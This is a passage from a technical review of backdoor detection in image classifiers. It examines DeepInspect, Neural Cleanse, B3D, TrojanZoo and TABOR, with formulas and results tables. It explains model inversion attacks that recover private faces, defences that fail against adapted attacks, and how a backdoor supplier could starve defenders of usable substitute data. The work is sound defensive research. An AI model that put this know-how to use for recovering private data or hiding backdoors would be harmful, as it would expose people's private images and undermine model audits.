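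The two groups also dropped GMI's prior term. An and colleagues found that removing the term or increasing its weight made little difference, and that a discriminator could rate blurred reconstructions as more natural than real photographs. They suspect that by the end of training the discriminator has learned to spot tiny flaws in one generator's output rather than to recognise a natural face. Struppek and colleagues objected that the term pulls images towards the public data and away from the private data.

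### Inversion in 2025 and 2026

Later methods mostly make the result depend less on the public data. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, search the generator's intermediate features as well as its latent vector, within limits that keep the image realistic. Another approach, which the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes, fine-tunes the generator on the most stable reconstructions, so that its output gradually shifts from public faces towards private ones.

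Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise from it step by step, now rival adversarial networks as image generators. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) explains why diffusion models are awkward to use for inversion. A standard diffusion network estimates the noise, but an inversion attack's extra conditions apply to the clean image. The paper's attack therefore uses one network to predict the noise and another to predict the clean image, and attaches the conditions to the second. Plug & Play with StyleGAN2 is still the usual high-resolution benchmark, and Smith and colleagues based their 2026 tests on it.

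Those tests suggest that earlier work underestimated how much training data can be recovered from a model. Smith and colleagues kept the generator, went back from the Poincaré distance to two forms of cross-entropy, and made the steps ten times larger. On an unprotected ResNet-152 trained on the FaceScrub collection, the share of rebuilt faces that a separate classifier recognised rose from 82.3% to 96.9%.

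These scores depend heavily on which classifier judges the images. Smith and colleagues scored the same images again with a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. The score fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for the unprotected model, and rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for a model that had itself been trained this way. A defender should therefore not rely on a single classifier to measure the quality of a substitute dataset.

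### Protection against inversion

People who publish models have good reason to prevent inversion, because attackers can use it to recover private faces, but the same countermeasures also block a defender who needs substitute data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) divides these countermeasures into changes to training, changes to the model's outputs, and monitoring of queries. The last two affect only people who use the model through a service. Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding the reported confidence to the nearest 0.05 was enough to make their rebuilt faces unrecognisable.

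Even without such protection, inverting a model through a service can be slow. Fredrikson and colleagues needed about 20,000 queries, at 70 milliseconds each, to estimate a single gradient, so rebuilding one face from either of their larger networks would have taken 50 to 80 days. One version of Mirror uses a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. Two commercial face-recognition services gave all of its images the intended label, and another model gave the same label to at least half of them.

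For a defender who holds the weights, the only protections against inversion that matter are those applied during training. The best known is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. It does little against inversion, because inversion searches for features shared by the examples of a class. On handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues still extracted private information under a very strict privacy setting, and tightening the protection sometimes made the attack more successful. *Beyond Homophily* (2026) also finds that differential privacy only slightly hinders inversion, and describes practical protection as an open problem.

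Some newer defences are built specifically to disrupt the attacker's gradients. NegLS does so by changing the labels used in training, and Trap-MID by planting a trapdoor in the model. Smith and colleagues tested both on the FaceScrub task, along with AT-AT, an experimental training method that deliberately makes the model *less* resistant to adversarial examples:

| Training | Accuracy on real faces | Recognised, standard attack | Recognised, best attack |
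|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| AT-AT | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

NegLS and Trap-MID worked mostly against one particular choice of loss and step size. A defender who gets poor images from a model should therefore try other losses and step sizes before giving up.

Only AT-AT withstood the adapted attacks. Smith and colleagues don't consider it a practical defence because small perturbations fool its models so easily. More generally, they found that models that better resist adversarial examples also leak more of their training data, probably because they rely on features that people can see. But someone who supplies a backdoored model has no reason to care whether it is easy to fool. The supplier could train it the way AT-AT does and keep nearly all of its ordinary accuracy, while leaving a defender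 with hardly any usable substitute images.

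## DeepInspect, from inverted images to a verdict on the model

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses model inversion, previously a privacy attack, to look for backdoors. The defender is a user who has received a finished model from a supplier they don't trust. They have no training data or clean copy of the model, and they don't know which class an attacker might have chosen. DeepInspect rebuilds a few images of every class, trains a second network on them to produce triggers, and reports a backdoor if some class needs a much smaller trigger than the others.

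### Inverted images for every class

DeepInspect first runs Fredrikson and colleagues' pixel search on each class in turn. For their timing experiments, Chen and colleagues rebuilt five images per class, which comes to 50 for a ten-digit classifier and 13,110 for a face model with 2,622 classes. The paper doesn't show these images or measure their quality, so it is hard to tell how much the later steps depend on how good the images are.

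The set has to cover every class. *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) later explained why. If the model assigns nearly all of the substitute images to one class, the search finds a tiny trigger for that class because the images are already in it, and the class looks like a backdoor target even in a clean model. With model inversion, the defender chooses how many images to generate for each class.

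Dong and colleagues also set two conditions for a good substitute set, neither of which inversion alone guarantees. Adding the real trigger to its images must make the model assign them to the target class, and few other small changes should have the same effect.

### One generator for all classes

At this point Neural Cleanse would run a separate search for each class. DeepInspect instead trains a single network, a conditional generator $G(z,t)$, which takes a list of random numbers $z$ and a class $t$ and produces a candidate trigger with the same dimensions as an image. The suspect model $D$ takes the place of the discriminator, but its weights stay fixed and only $G$ learns. One training step goes as follows:

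1. Take an inverted image $x$, draw the random numbers $z$, and pick a class $t$ at random.
2. Compute $G(z,t)$ and add it to the image.
3. Run $x+G(z,t)$ through the suspect model.
4. Compute the loss, and adjust the weights of $G$ to lower it.

The loss combines three terms:

$$L_{\text{trigger}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log D_t(x+G(z,t))\big]$$

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(D_{\text{prob}}(x+G(z,t))-1)^2\big]$$

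$$L_{\text{pert}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0,\ \lVert G(z,t)\rVert_1 - s)\big]$$

$$L = L_{\text{trigger}} + \gamma_1 L_{\text{GAN}} + \gamma_2 L_{\text{pert}}$$

$L_{\text{trigger}}$ is low when the model assigns the changed image to class $t$. It serves the same purpose as the cross-entropy loss in Neural Cleanse.

The stated purpose of the adversarial term, $L_{\text{GAN}}$, is to make the changed image indistinguishable from the original. But $D$ is a classifier with no output for realism, and the paper doesn't define $D_{\text{prob}}$. If it means the confidence in class $t$, minimizing $L_{\text{GAN}}$ raises that confidence, just as minimizing $L_{\text{trigger}}$ does. At a confidence of 0.9, for example, $L_{\text{trigger}}$ is 0.105 and $L_{\text{GAN}}$ is 0.01, and both go to zero as the confidence approaches 1.

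$L_{\text{pert}}$ is a hinge loss that penalises only the part of the trigger's size above a threshold $s$ set by the defender. The size is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. With $s=10$, a trigger of size 14 gets a penalty of 4, and triggers of size 8 and size 2 get none. DeepInspect's penalty therefore does not push triggers below the threshold, whereas Neural Cleanse penalises the mask's full size and so keeps shrinking a trigger as long as it still works.

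The weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ balance the triggers' success against their size. Chen and colleagues choose them so that the generated triggers reach an attack success rate of at least 95%, a looser requirement than the 99% in Neural Cleanse. The defender has only inverted images, so this rate must refer to them.

DeepInspect adds its trigger to the image's pixel values, whereas Neural Cleanse replaces them, as the BadNets attacker does. To turn a corner white, DeepInspect has to add 1 to a black pixel but only 0.4 to a pixel with a brightness of 0.6. $G$ never receives the image, so it can't adjust the amount to each pixel. Clipping the result at 1 would solve this for a white square but not for a grey one, and the paper doesn't mention clipping.

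For images of 224×224 pixels, Chen and colleagues found that training a generator large enough to produce whole triggers took too much computation and was too unstable. They therefore trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and then reconstructs it, on the inverted images. They placed its decoder, the half that reconstructs the image, between $G$ and $D$, so that $G$ only has to produce a code. The defender can then find only triggers the decoder can produce, and because the decoder was trained on inverted images, these may not include a sharp-edged square.

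### Running time

A shared generator saves time because much of what it learns is useful for every class, such as which parts of the image the model reacts to and how strongly. Neural Cleanse starts from scratch for each class, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of classes. When there are few classes, training a generator isn't worth the effort. Chen and colleagues timed both methods on one graphics card and reported only the ratios. The last column below converts these to a common unit, the average time Neural Cleanse took for one class of the same model.

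| Model | Classes | DeepInspect compared with Neural Cleanse | DeepInspect's total time, in Neural Cleanse classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 1.7 times slower | 17 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 1.2 times slower | 52 |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 5.3 times faster | 189 |
| Faces (VGGFace) | 2,622 | 9.7 times faster | 270 |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of classes rises 262-fold and the figure in the last column rises 16-fold. That figure still rises partly because the defender has to invert images for every class, no matter how they find the triggers.

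Chen and colleagues included inversion time in the totals for both methods. A defender with clean images could run Neural Cleanse without inversion, so DeepInspect's speed advantage would be smaller for them than in the table.

### The outlier test

After training, the generator supplies a trigger for each class, and DeepInspect compares their sizes. Suppose that a ten-class model yields these:

$$6,\ 20,\ 22,\ 23,\ 24,\ 25,\ 26,\ 27,\ 28,\ 30$$

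The median is 24.5. Only unusually *small* triggers are suspicious, so the test keeps the five sizes below the median and computes how far each lies from it: 18.5, 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The median of these deviations is 2.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 3.71, which would estimate the standard deviation if the sizes followed a normal distribution. The deviation factor of the smallest trigger is then

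$$\frac{24.5-6}{3.71} = 4.99 .$$

DeepInspect flags a class when this factor exceeds 2, so the class whose trigger has size 6 is the suspected target. The next smallest trigger, with size 20, has a factor of 1.21.

Chen and colleagues actually run the test on the hinge value, which is the amount by which a trigger's size exceeds $s$, or 0 if it doesn't. With $s=10$, the smallest trigger's value would be 0 and its factor 3.91, so the verdict would stay the same. But if the defender set $s$ above 30, all ten values would be 0 and the test would have no differences to compare.

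With so few classes, the spread is estimated from only a few numbers. If the model were clean and its smallest size were 15 instead of 6, the factor for that size would be 2.56, and the test would wrongly flag the model. Dong and colleagues found that a similar test performed poorly in some cases because the sizes didn't follow a normal distribution, especially when there were few classes. They added a rule of thumb that checks whether a mask is smaller than a quarter of the median size. In the example, a quarter of the median is 6.1, so the rule would flag the 6 but not the 15.

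Models with many classes have the opposite problem. In a normal distribution, 2.28% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, so a clean model with 1,000 classes should have about 23 beyond the cutoff by chance, and one with 2,622 classes about 60. (Chen and colleagues give the significance level as 5%, which is roughly the figure for both tails together.) Neural Cleanse, which uses a similar test, flagged 23 clean classes on its 1,283-class face model, where about 29 would be expected by chance.

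Yet Chen and colleagues report no false alarms on any model without a backdoor, including the largest. If so, the sizes can't have followed a normal distribution. The hinge might explain this, because the hinge term doesn't fall any further once a trigger shrinks below the threshold. The sizes for clean classes could then bunch up just above the threshold, with hardly any much smaller than the rest. That would be good for the detector, but a defender couldn't then choose a false-alarm rate with the formula for the significance level, which is what the paper proposes.

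### Results on five backdoored models

Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in five models. They used BadNets with a white square for the digit and traffic sign models, and the Trojan Attack with a square or a watermark for the three larger ones. The Trojan Attack was designed for an attacker who has no training data and, like DeepInspect, rebuilds images from the model, so attackers in this field used model inversion before defenders did.

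| Backdoored model | Trigger's share of the image | Attack success rate | Deviation factor | Attack success rate after repair | Deviation factor after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1% | 100.0% | 3.59 | 7.4% | 1.56 |
| Traffic signs | 1% | 98.9% | 3.15 | 8.8% | 1.42 |
| ResNet-18 | 3% | 98.3% | 3.82 | 9.4% | 1.67 |
| Faces, square | 7% | 99.9% | 6.91 | 9.7% | 1.79 |
| Faces, watermark | 7% | 97.4% | 6.68 | 8.9% | 1.82 |

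All five backdoored models scored above the cutoff of 2 and all the clean models scored below it, which Chen and colleagues report as 0% false positives and 0% false negatives. They averaged each experiment over ten runs, but they tested only five backdoored models. A method that misses 45% of backdoors would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

On traffic signs, DeepInspect detected square triggers of every size tested, up to 16×16 pixels, a quarter of the image. Neural Cleanse missed the 2×2, 12×12 and 16×16 squares.

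The DeepInspect paper tested a backdoor on digit images that makes the model assign each image carrying the trigger to one of several target classes at random. DeepInspect detected the backdoor with three and with five target classes, but not with seven. Neural Cleanse missed it every time.

DeepInspect's success with three and five targets is surprising, given how its outlier test works. Suppose three of the ten classes had sizes of 6, 7 and 8, and the others were between 23 and 30. Three of the five deviations below the median would then be large, so the median deviation would be 16.5, and the smallest trigger's factor would drop to 0.76. A standard test that uses deviations on both sides of the median would still give 4.16. For DeepInspect to detect three targets, their triggers must have had quite different sizes. This is plausible, because the planted trigger alone sends only about a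 third of the images to each target class, and the generator has to find some further change for the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest changing $L_{\text{trigger}}$ to accept several target classes at once, but didn't test this.

DeepInspect also considers an attacker who knows the method. This attacker could choose a source and a target class that are already easy to confuse, so that the trigger for the target class isn't noticeably smaller than the triggers for other classes. According to the paper, such a backdoor should be harder to detect but also less effective.

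### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

Chen and colleagues conclude that DeepInspect offers "superior detection performance" compared with earlier work. In their experiments, however, they ran Neural Cleanse on the inverted images too. This is a reasonable way to test which search works better with poor data, but it doesn't show how DeepInspect compares with Neural Cleanse when the latter is run on real images, as it was designed to be.

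The inverted images may have made Neural Cleanse less effective. With real images, Wang and colleagues used it to detect traffic-sign triggers of up to 14×14 pixels, but in the DeepInspect experiments it missed a 12×12 square. The models and training runs differed, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

Chen and colleagues also ran both methods on clean data and found comparable detection performance, though they give no figures. On this evidence, DeepInspect is more accurate only when the defender has no clean images. A defender who has them has reason to prefer it only for its speed on models with many classes.

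### Repairing the model with inverted images

After detection, the defender can vary $z$ to generate many different triggers for the suspected target class, whereas Neural Cleanse returns one. Chen and colleagues added such triggers to 15% of the inverted images, left their labels unchanged, and fine-tuned the model for ten epochs on the stamped and unstamped images together. They set aside another 10% of the inverted images to choose training settings. If they had only the 50 images from the timing experiment for the digit model, seven or eight of them carried a trigger.

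The repair lowered the attack success rate to between 7.4% and 9.7%. All five repaired models also passed DeepInspect's test, although the face models came close to the cutoff. Clean accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on the digit, traffic-sign and ResNet-18 models, and fell by 0.7 and 0.5 points on the two face models. So the inverted images evidently contain enough information about each class to preserve the classifier's accuracy during fine-tuning.

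With clean data, the same repair brought the attack success rate down to about 3%, so the substitute images left the attacker with roughly three times as many successful attempts. This could matter a lot for a face-recognition system, because an attacker with the square trigger would still reach the target identity in nearly 10% of attempts, compared with about 0.04% if the model spread faces evenly across 2,622 classes. The repaired model also passes the test that found the backdoor, so running DeepInspect again wouldn't reveal what is left of it.

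### Whether DeepInspect is a black-box method

Chen and colleagues present DeepInspect as the first "black-box" method for detecting backdoors, one that only sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs. They list among the limitations of Neural Cleanse that it needs white-box access, which includes the model's weights. They write that DeepInspect needs only the size of the input, the number of classes and the model's confidence scores. An outside company could then inspect a model over the internet.

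Their description of the training doesn't fit this. If $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights and $x'$ for the changed image $x+G(z,t)$, the gradient of the trigger loss is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{trigger}}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{trigger}}}{\partial x'}\,\frac{\partial G(z,t)}{\partial \theta}.$$

The factor $\partial L_{\text{trigger}}/\partial x'$ describes how the suspect model's loss changes with each pixel. Computing it usually means working backwards through the model's layers, which requires the weights. Model inversion needs the same quantity, as does Neural Cleanse, so the first two steps of DeepInspect both depend on gradients.

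Later work on black-box detection rejected DeepInspect's "black-box" label. Dong and colleagues wrote that the term in DeepInspect means having no clean dataset, and that the method still requires the model's gradients. Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, likewise concluded that it isn't strictly black-box, because it needs the model's parameters to train the generator. Their reading seems right, because the DeepInspect paper doesn't describe estimating gradients from queries, and without that an outside company couldn't run the method as described.

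Such estimates are slow, as the privacy attack of Fredrikson and colleagues showed. Estimating the gradient by changing one value at a time takes 150,529 queries for a single 224×224 colour image, and training the generator requires new gradients at every step.

B3D, the method of Dong and colleagues, shows what a true black-box search looks like. It keeps the objective of Neural Cleanse, here called $F$, but stores for each pixel a probability $q$ that the mask covers it. At each step it draws $k=50$ random masks $m_j$ made of zeros and ones, measures $F$ for each by querying the model, and computes

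$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} F(m_j, p)\cdot 2(m_j - q),$$

where $p$ is the current colour pattern. A pixel that tends to appear in masks with a high $F$ gets a positive value in $\hat g$, and the search lowers its probability. Another 50 random samples serve to improve the colours. That makes about 100 queries per image and step, whatever the size of the image, although the estimate is noisy.

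A variant called B3D-SS also does without clean images. It starts from random images and changes them, again using only queries, until the model assigns 100 of them to each class. This is model inversion under another name, so the results are relevant to DeepInspect. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for 200 CIFAR-10 models, 172 traffic-sign models and 200 models trained on ten ImageNet classes:

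| Method | Images | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Clean | 95.0% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| B3D | Clean | 97.5% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| B3D-SS | Synthetic | 97.5% | 100.0% | 95.5% |

Synthetic images barely reduced the detector's accuracy here, and the sample is much larger than five models. But "correct" only means correct about whether the model has a backdoor. In 59 of the 129 backdoored traffic-sign models, B3D-SS flagged at least one clean class along with the real target. B3D did the same in 58 models using clean images, so the synthetic images weren't the cause. Dong and colleagues think that poisoning one class can create shortcuts into others.

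For the ImageNet column, Dong and colleagues used pictures from BigGAN, a ready-made image generator, because images that started from random noise worked poorly at 224×224 pixels. Three of the five models in the DeepInspect experiments had inputs of this size, and for those Chen and colleagues relied on images from a pixel search. Their search used real gradients, which may have helped, but the good results on the large models most need confirmation.

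Guo and colleagues went further than B3D by using only the model's final label, without confidence scores. They reached a detection accuracy of at least 86.7%, but assumed 40 clean images per class. *DeBackdoor* (2025) also relies on queries and needs little data. It searches for triggers by simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

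### An independent test of DeepInspect

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) came closest to a replication in *TrojanZoo*, where they re-implemented eight attacks and a range of defences on one platform. For each attack, they trained ten backdoored models and averaged the anomaly score of the target class. This score is similar to DeepInspect's deviation factor and has the same cutoff of 2.

| Attack | DeepInspect, original paper | DeepInspect, TrojanZoo | Neural Cleanse, TrojanZoo |
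|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.15 to 3.59 | 0.54 | 3.08 |
| Trojan Attack | 3.82 to 6.91 | 0.46 | 2.69 |

On the other six attacks, DeepInspect scored between 0.01 and 0.76, so it didn't reach the cutoff on any of the eight. Neural Cleanse exceeded the cutoff on six. DeepInspect was faster, taking 410 seconds compared with 1,800 for Neural Cleanse, although none of the datasets in the study had more than 100 classes. In the original timings, by contrast, Neural Cleanse was faster on models with 10 and 43 classes.

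The outlier test probably doesn't explain the low scores. Pang and colleagues used deviations on both sides of the median, but this gives the same result, 4.99, for the ten invented sizes above. The generator could also find small triggers. For BadNets, its trigger for the target class had a mask of 9.65, compared with 9 for the planted trigger, though it overlapped less with the planted trigger than Neural Cleanse's did. A score of 0.54 means that the size for the target class was close to the median. Either the clean classes had triggers about as small, or their sizes varied so much that the target class didn't stand out.

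The implementation may be at fault. TrojanZoo's code documentation, trojanvision's *model_inspection*, gives a default of 20 training epochs for the generator, which may be too few. The default sample ratio of 0.1 also suggests that the code uses a tenth of an existing dataset instead of inverted images. If so, the experiment didn't test model inversion, and its result would instead contradict Chen and colleagues' claim that DeepInspect performs about as well as Neural Cleanse on clean data.

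DeepInspect's perfect detection record comes from its inventors' own tests on five models, and it was not matched on the 80 models of Pang and colleagues. The B3D-SS results better support the use of substitute images, at least when the images are small, but B3D-SS searches one class at a time. The shared generator, which makes DeepInspect fast, is the part with the weakest independent support.

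## What makes a recovered trigger faithful

In the TrojanZoo tests, DeepInspect's trigger for BadNets was almost exactly as large as the planted one, but most of its pixels were in the wrong place. Whether that counts as a successful recovery depends on what the defender wants the trigger for. There are four standards, and a recovered trigger can meet some of them and fail others:

| Standard | How researchers measure it |
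|---|---|
| It looks like the planted trigger (visual fidelity) | Overlap between the two masks, or the difference between their pixels |
| It activates the planted backdoor (functional fidelity) | Its effect inside the model, compared with that of the planted trigger |
| It names the right target class | Whether that class stands out in the outlier test |
| It lets the defender remove the backdoor | The planted trigger's success rate after unlearning |

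Checking any of these requires knowing the planted trigger or its target class, so all the figures come from researchers who planted the backdoors themselves. A real defender can measure only the recovered trigger's size and how often it works on the available images.

### How the standards come apart

Suppose the planted trigger is a 4×4 white square and the search returns the same square two columns too far left. The two squares share 8 pixels and together cover 24, so their overlap is 8/24, or 0.33. But image classifiers usually apply the same filters across the whole image, so the shifted square may work almost as well as the planted one.

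A recovered trigger can also closely match the real one and still fail to activate the backdoor. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) describes BELT, an attack that weakens the model's response to near-copies of the trigger while the trigger itself stays effective.

A universal adversarial perturbation aimed at the target class is harder to recognise as a failure because it has the right class and a high attack success rate. But if the pattern doesn't use the backdoor, fine-tuning on it might leave the planted trigger as effective as before. A defender who happens to have a clean model trained for the same task can test the pattern on it. If the pattern works there too, it probably doesn't depend on the backdoor.

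The opposite happened with the face models that Wang and colleagues backdoored with the Trojan Attack. Unlearning worked even though the recovered triggers looked wrong. Visual fidelity has no clear meaning for some backdoors, such as HCB, which can use a smile as the trigger. A smile has no fixed pixels to compare with a recovered trigger, but in the *Isolate Trigger* tests, the repair still lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 1.78%.

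### TrojanZoo's measures and results

Pang and colleagues measure visual fidelity by mask Jaccard similarity. Let $P$ be the set of pixels that the planted trigger's mask covers, even partly, and $R$ the corresponding set for the recovered mask. The similarity is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

$$J = \frac{|P\cap R|}{|P\cup R|}.$$

A score of 1 means that the masks cover the same pixels, and 0 means that they don't overlap. Colour doesn't affect the score, so a black square in the place of a white one would score 1.

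Their other two measures are the mask L1 norm, which is the size of the recovered mask, and the anomaly index, which is the target class's outlier score and counts as suspicious above 2. Neither measures the trigger's location or shape.

The table gives the anomaly index, mask size and mask similarity, in that order, for six attacks. Each attack plants a trigger of 3×3 pixels, so the correct mask size is 9. TABOR extends Neural Cleanse, and ABS looks for single neurons that strongly raise one class's score.

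| Attack | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | DeepInspect | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.08 / 4.98 / 0.55 | 3.26 / 5.63 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 9.65 / 0.25 | 3.02 / 17.74 / 0.42 |
| Trojan Attack | 2.69 / 4.65 / 0.70 | 2.49 / 4.47 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 6.88 / 0.17 | 4.16 / 17.91 / 0.55 |
| Reflection Backdoor (trigger imitates a reflection) | 2.48 / 2.64 / 0.89 | 2.32 / 3.03 / 0.70 | 0.39 / 4.77 / 0.30 | 4.10 / 17.60 / 0.70 |
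| Latent Backdoor (built to survive fine-tuning) | 2.12 / 7.52 / 0.21 | 2.01 / 7.65 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 20.17 / 0.21 | 2.88 / 17.29 / 0.42 |
| ABE (makes activations for stamped and clean images alike) | 2.67 / 5.84 / 0.42 | 2.44 / 5.65 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 10.21 / 0.30 | 8.45 / 17.46 / 0.31 |
| IMC (adjusts trigger and model together) | 1.66 / 8.63 / 0.13 | 1.89 / 8.69 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 12.78 / 0.25 | 3.15 / 17.67 / 0.31 |

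Strong detection here doesn't mean that the recovered trigger closely matches the planted one. Against ABE, ABS has by far the strongest detection result in the table, but its trigger overlaps less with the planted one than Neural Cleanse's does. Pang and colleagues suggest this is because ABS rebuilds the trigger from the single most abnormal neuron, while the planted trigger may act through several. Size is also a poor guide to similarity. Against IMC, Neural Cleanse's mask was nearly the right size, at 8.63, but its similarity was only 0.13.

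The similarity scores are coarser than they look. Every score for Neural Cleanse, TABOR and ABS is consistent with comparing nine planted pixels to eight recovered ones. If they were calculated that way, TABOR scored 0.70 on BadNets and Neural Cleanse 0.55 because TABOR recovered seven correct pixels instead of six.

DeepInspect's scores are also hard to interpret, because its trigger is a single image of changes to add to the input, with no separate mask. The score therefore depends on which changes count as part of the trigger. If DeepInspect changes the right nine pixels strongly and 91 others very slightly, the similarity is 0.09 if every change counts and 1 if the slight ones are ignored. Chen and colleagues report how large DeepInspect's triggers are and how often they work, but not how closely they resemble the planted ones. The scores in the table therefore come only from TrojanZoo's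 version of the method, which probably ran on real images.

### How TABOR aims for a closer match

Neural Cleanse penalises only the size of the mask, and many small patterns look nothing like a trigger. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, examined the wrong patterns that this search returned on traffic-sign models. Some were very large or scattered, and others covered the sign itself. Even a correct find could spill over the edges of the planted trigger. TABOR adds four penalties to the search to discourage these errors:

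$$R_1 = \lambda_1 E(m) + \lambda_2 E\big((1-m)\odot\Delta\big)$$

$$R_2 = \lambda_3\, s(m) + \lambda_4\, s\big((1-m)\odot\Delta\big)$$

$$R_3 = \lambda_5\, \ell\big(y, f(x\odot(1-m))\big)$$

$$R_4 = \lambda_6\, \ell\big(t, f(m\odot\Delta)\big)$$

As before, $m$ is the mask, $\Delta$ the colour pattern, $t$ the suspected target class and $\ell$ the cross-entropy loss. The $\lambda$s are weights.

- $R_1$ keeps the trigger small. $E$ adds the L1 and L2 norms, and the second term removes colour outside the mask.
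- $R_2$ discourages scattered pixels. $s$ adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. For a solid 4×4 square away from the image's border it is 16, and for 16 isolated pixels it is 64, although Neural Cleanse would penalise both masks equally.
- $R_3$ discourages patterns that hide the object. It is low if the model still recognises the true class $y$ after the masked area has gone black, which is unlikely when the mask covers the middle of a stop sign.
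- $R_4$ is low if the pattern reaches the target class on an otherwise black image, without help from the rest of the picture. Together with $R_1$, it discourages pixels that contribute nothing.

Only $R_3$ uses the reference images, and unlike the search in Neural Cleanse, it requires their correct labels. With a substitute dataset, those labels would be the model's own predictions.

Guo and colleagues score likeness by precision, the share of the recovered mask that lies inside the planted trigger, and recall, the share of the planted trigger that the recovered mask covers. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. For the square shifted by two columns, all three are 0.5. They planted triggers of five sizes in two corners for each shape, so each row below averages ten models:

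| Images | Planted trigger | F1, Neural Cleanse | F1, TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 32×32 | White square | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Traffic signs, 32×32 | Firefox logo | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | Black square | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | Firefox logo | 0.09 | 0.21 |

(The averages count cases without any overlap as 0 and correct one printed score that doesn't match its own precision and recall.)

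On ImageNet, Neural Cleanse never covered more than 13.5% of the planted trigger. TABOR usually covered more, but often still missed part of it. For a 12×12 white square in the bottom right corner of the traffic signs, 98% of TABOR's mask lay inside the trigger, but the mask covered only half of it. Half the square may be enough to activate the backdoor.

TABOR's penalties depend on the assumption that attackers prefer simple triggers and avoid covering the object in the image. Guo and colleagues therefore considered only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners. But attackers have good reason to use other patterns. When Pang and colleagues replaced a faint 3×3 square with nine faint pixels at random positions, BadNets' attack success rate rose from 72.4% to 97.6%. $R_2$ would steer the search away from this kind of trigger.

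TrojanZoo also did not reproduce TABOR's advantage. In the six attacks above, TABOR's mask was more similar to the planted mask than Neural Cleanse's was in one case, less similar in two, and equally similar in three. The planted triggers in these attacks were smaller than any that Guo and colleagues tested, which may partly explain the difference.

### Whether an inexact trigger is good enough

Many researchers have treated visual fidelity as unimportant. *Isolate Trigger* summarises their reasons before disagreeing with them. Even when a search found the right target class, its trigger often looked little like the planted one, but unlearning still worked. The paper cites earlier work in which unlearning with randomly generated images brought the attack success rate below 30%, as long as the defender knew the target class. That is still a high rate, but the repaired face models in Neural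 Cleanse support the same view with much lower attack success rates.

The main objection in *Isolate Trigger* concerns attacks that hide the trigger behind source features, the ordinary features of the images to which the attacker adds it. CASSOCK, for example, lays a coloured square over a person's facial features. According to the paper, a model usually learns ordinary features over many epochs and a backdoor over only a few, so a gradient search changes more pixels in and around those features than in the trigger. On face models, Neural Cleanse tended to produce a face instead of the trigger. If a defender then trains the model to unlearn that face, the real trigger may still work.

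The Isolate Trigger method tries to keep ordinary features out of the search in two stages:

1. It trains a network to generate changes that strengthen an image's *original* class, then reverses their sign. This moves the image away from its own class without adding features of another. Because the search has no chosen destination, it doesn't have to run once for every class.
2. It disturbs the image at different locations and measures how much more the suspect model's output changes than that of a model trained on clean data. It treats the locations with the largest differences as ordinary features and those with the smallest as noise, and allows the trigger only in between.

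The second stage requires a clean comparison model, which the defender trains on a small set of clean images. A defender who has only the suspect model would need to train the comparison model on substitute data.

As evidence that precision matters, the paper compares six backdoored models. The middle column gives the average difference per pixel between the recovered and planted triggers, where lower is closer:

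| Planted backdoor | Pixel difference | Attack success rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Two patches, digits | 0.0026 | 0.04% |
| BadNets, digits | 0.0052 | 0.10% |
| BadNets, traffic signs | 0.0224 | 0.13% |
| CASSOCK, faces | 0.0708 | 0.22% |
| Stripes over the whole image, digits | 0.2290 | 2.17% |
| Stripes over the whole image, traffic signs | 0.2897 | 2.60% |

Closer matches always came with better repairs. But the two weakest repairs both involve stripes that cover the entire image, and these may be hard to reproduce and hard to unlearn for separate reasons. A better test would repair one copy of a model with a precise trigger and another copy with an imprecise one. *Isolate Trigger* reports repairs only with its own triggers, so it can't show how much worse an imprecise trigger would have worked. The pixel difference is also a weak measure for small patches, because it averages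 over the whole image. If the real trigger is a 4×4 white square on a 32×32 image, even an empty trigger would have a difference of only about 0.016.

The detection results support its argument somewhat more. Under CASSOCK, Neural Cleanse identified 95% of the backdoored classes and Isolate Trigger 99%, although Neural Cleanse's trigger was about twice as far from the planted one as Isolate Trigger's. When the trigger was a smile, Neural Cleanse identified 72% and Isolate Trigger 99%. Neural Cleanse found only 10% of the backdoored classes when stripes covered the traffic signs, but its penalty on mask size probably explains that better than confusion with ordinary features does.

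The paper also reports a "functional integrity rate", the share of images that the model misclassifies once they carry the recovered trigger. This rate is closer to an attack success rate than to functional fidelity, because an adversarial perturbation could score just as highly. GangSweep, another generator-based method, reached a rate of 97% under the CASSOCK attack, with a pixel difference of 0.56.

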